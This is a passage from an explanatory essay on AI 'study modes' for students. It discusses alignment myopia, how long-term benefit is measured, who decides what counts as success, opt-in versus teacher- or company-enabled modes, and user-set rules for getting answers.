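Anderson and colleagues also doubt that instructions and interface design are enough. They argue that if a model's training rewards immediate approval, its underlying habits will keep conflicting with the mode built on top. This could explain a study mode that drifts back into giving answers, although an unclear instruction could have the same effect.

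### Who chooses the measure

Denton and colleagues use the term *alignment myopia* for training that focuses on immediate preferences and neglects long-term consequences. Their examples include a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive early on but gradually lost expertise. They don't test a training method, but they explain why changing the time period may not be enough.

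The warning comes from experience with recommender systems, the programs that choose posts and videos for people. Companies first optimized these for clicks and likes. Many later tried to optimize for long-term value, but usually measured it by whether people kept coming back, which can reward habits people regret. This measure would be especially misleading for learning, because a student who has understood the method may have less reason to return.

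Denton and colleagues also note that people use AI alongside many other influences, so later changes are hard to attribute to AI. Surveys and diaries that follow people for months are expensive for large numbers of users. Collecting more data could help, but Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups can be biased and threaten privacy. They favour following up only with people who consent and collecting as little data as possible.

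Even with perfect data, someone would have to decide what to count as success. A teacher might choose exam scores, a student might also count her free time, and a company might count renewed subscriptions. Denton and colleagues want developers to state whose welfare they are pursuing, over what period and by which values. A company offering a study mode could let each student choose a goal, and could publish how it measures progress towards that goal. The company would still decide which goals to offer, but outsiders could see the list and object to it.

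### Who would turn it on

An optional study mode avoids imposing lessons on people who don't want them, but it may miss the people it would help most. Students who choose it unprompted are probably already inclined to study. *AI is changing how students learn — or avoid learning* (Medzerian, 2025) describes research at the University of Southern California in which most students used AI as a shortcut unless their professors guided them towards more thoughtful use.

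Telling people how to use an assistant well may not be enough. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* describes an experiment in which 572 students at the University of Nottingham had a 15-minute lesson in Esperanto and about 20 minutes of practice. Some could use ChatGPT freely, some also got brief written advice on using it to learn, and the rest could only browse the web. On a test without help, neither ChatGPT group differed reliably from the others. Students with ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions.

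In schools, a teacher can turn on a mode for a whole class, so its use doesn't depend on each student choosing it. For teenagers, the company may make that choice. TechRadar's *ChatGPT refusing to do teenagers’ homework is exactly how AI should behave* welcomes a ChatGPT feature that refuses to give young people the answers they ask for. Nobody has that authority over adults studying alone, and giving it to the assistant would be paternalistic.

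Users could set a rule for themselves when they aren't in a hurry. The film rental study found that people chose more serious films for later than they felt like watching when the night came. An assistant could use this tendency by offering a study mode when a student describes her goals in September, rather than when she is trying to finish a problem at 11:40 pm. She might ask it to let her try statistics questions first unless she says she is in a hurry. On the night before the exam, she could say so and get the answer, "about 9%", immediately. If she said so every night, the assistant could ask whether she still wanted the rule.
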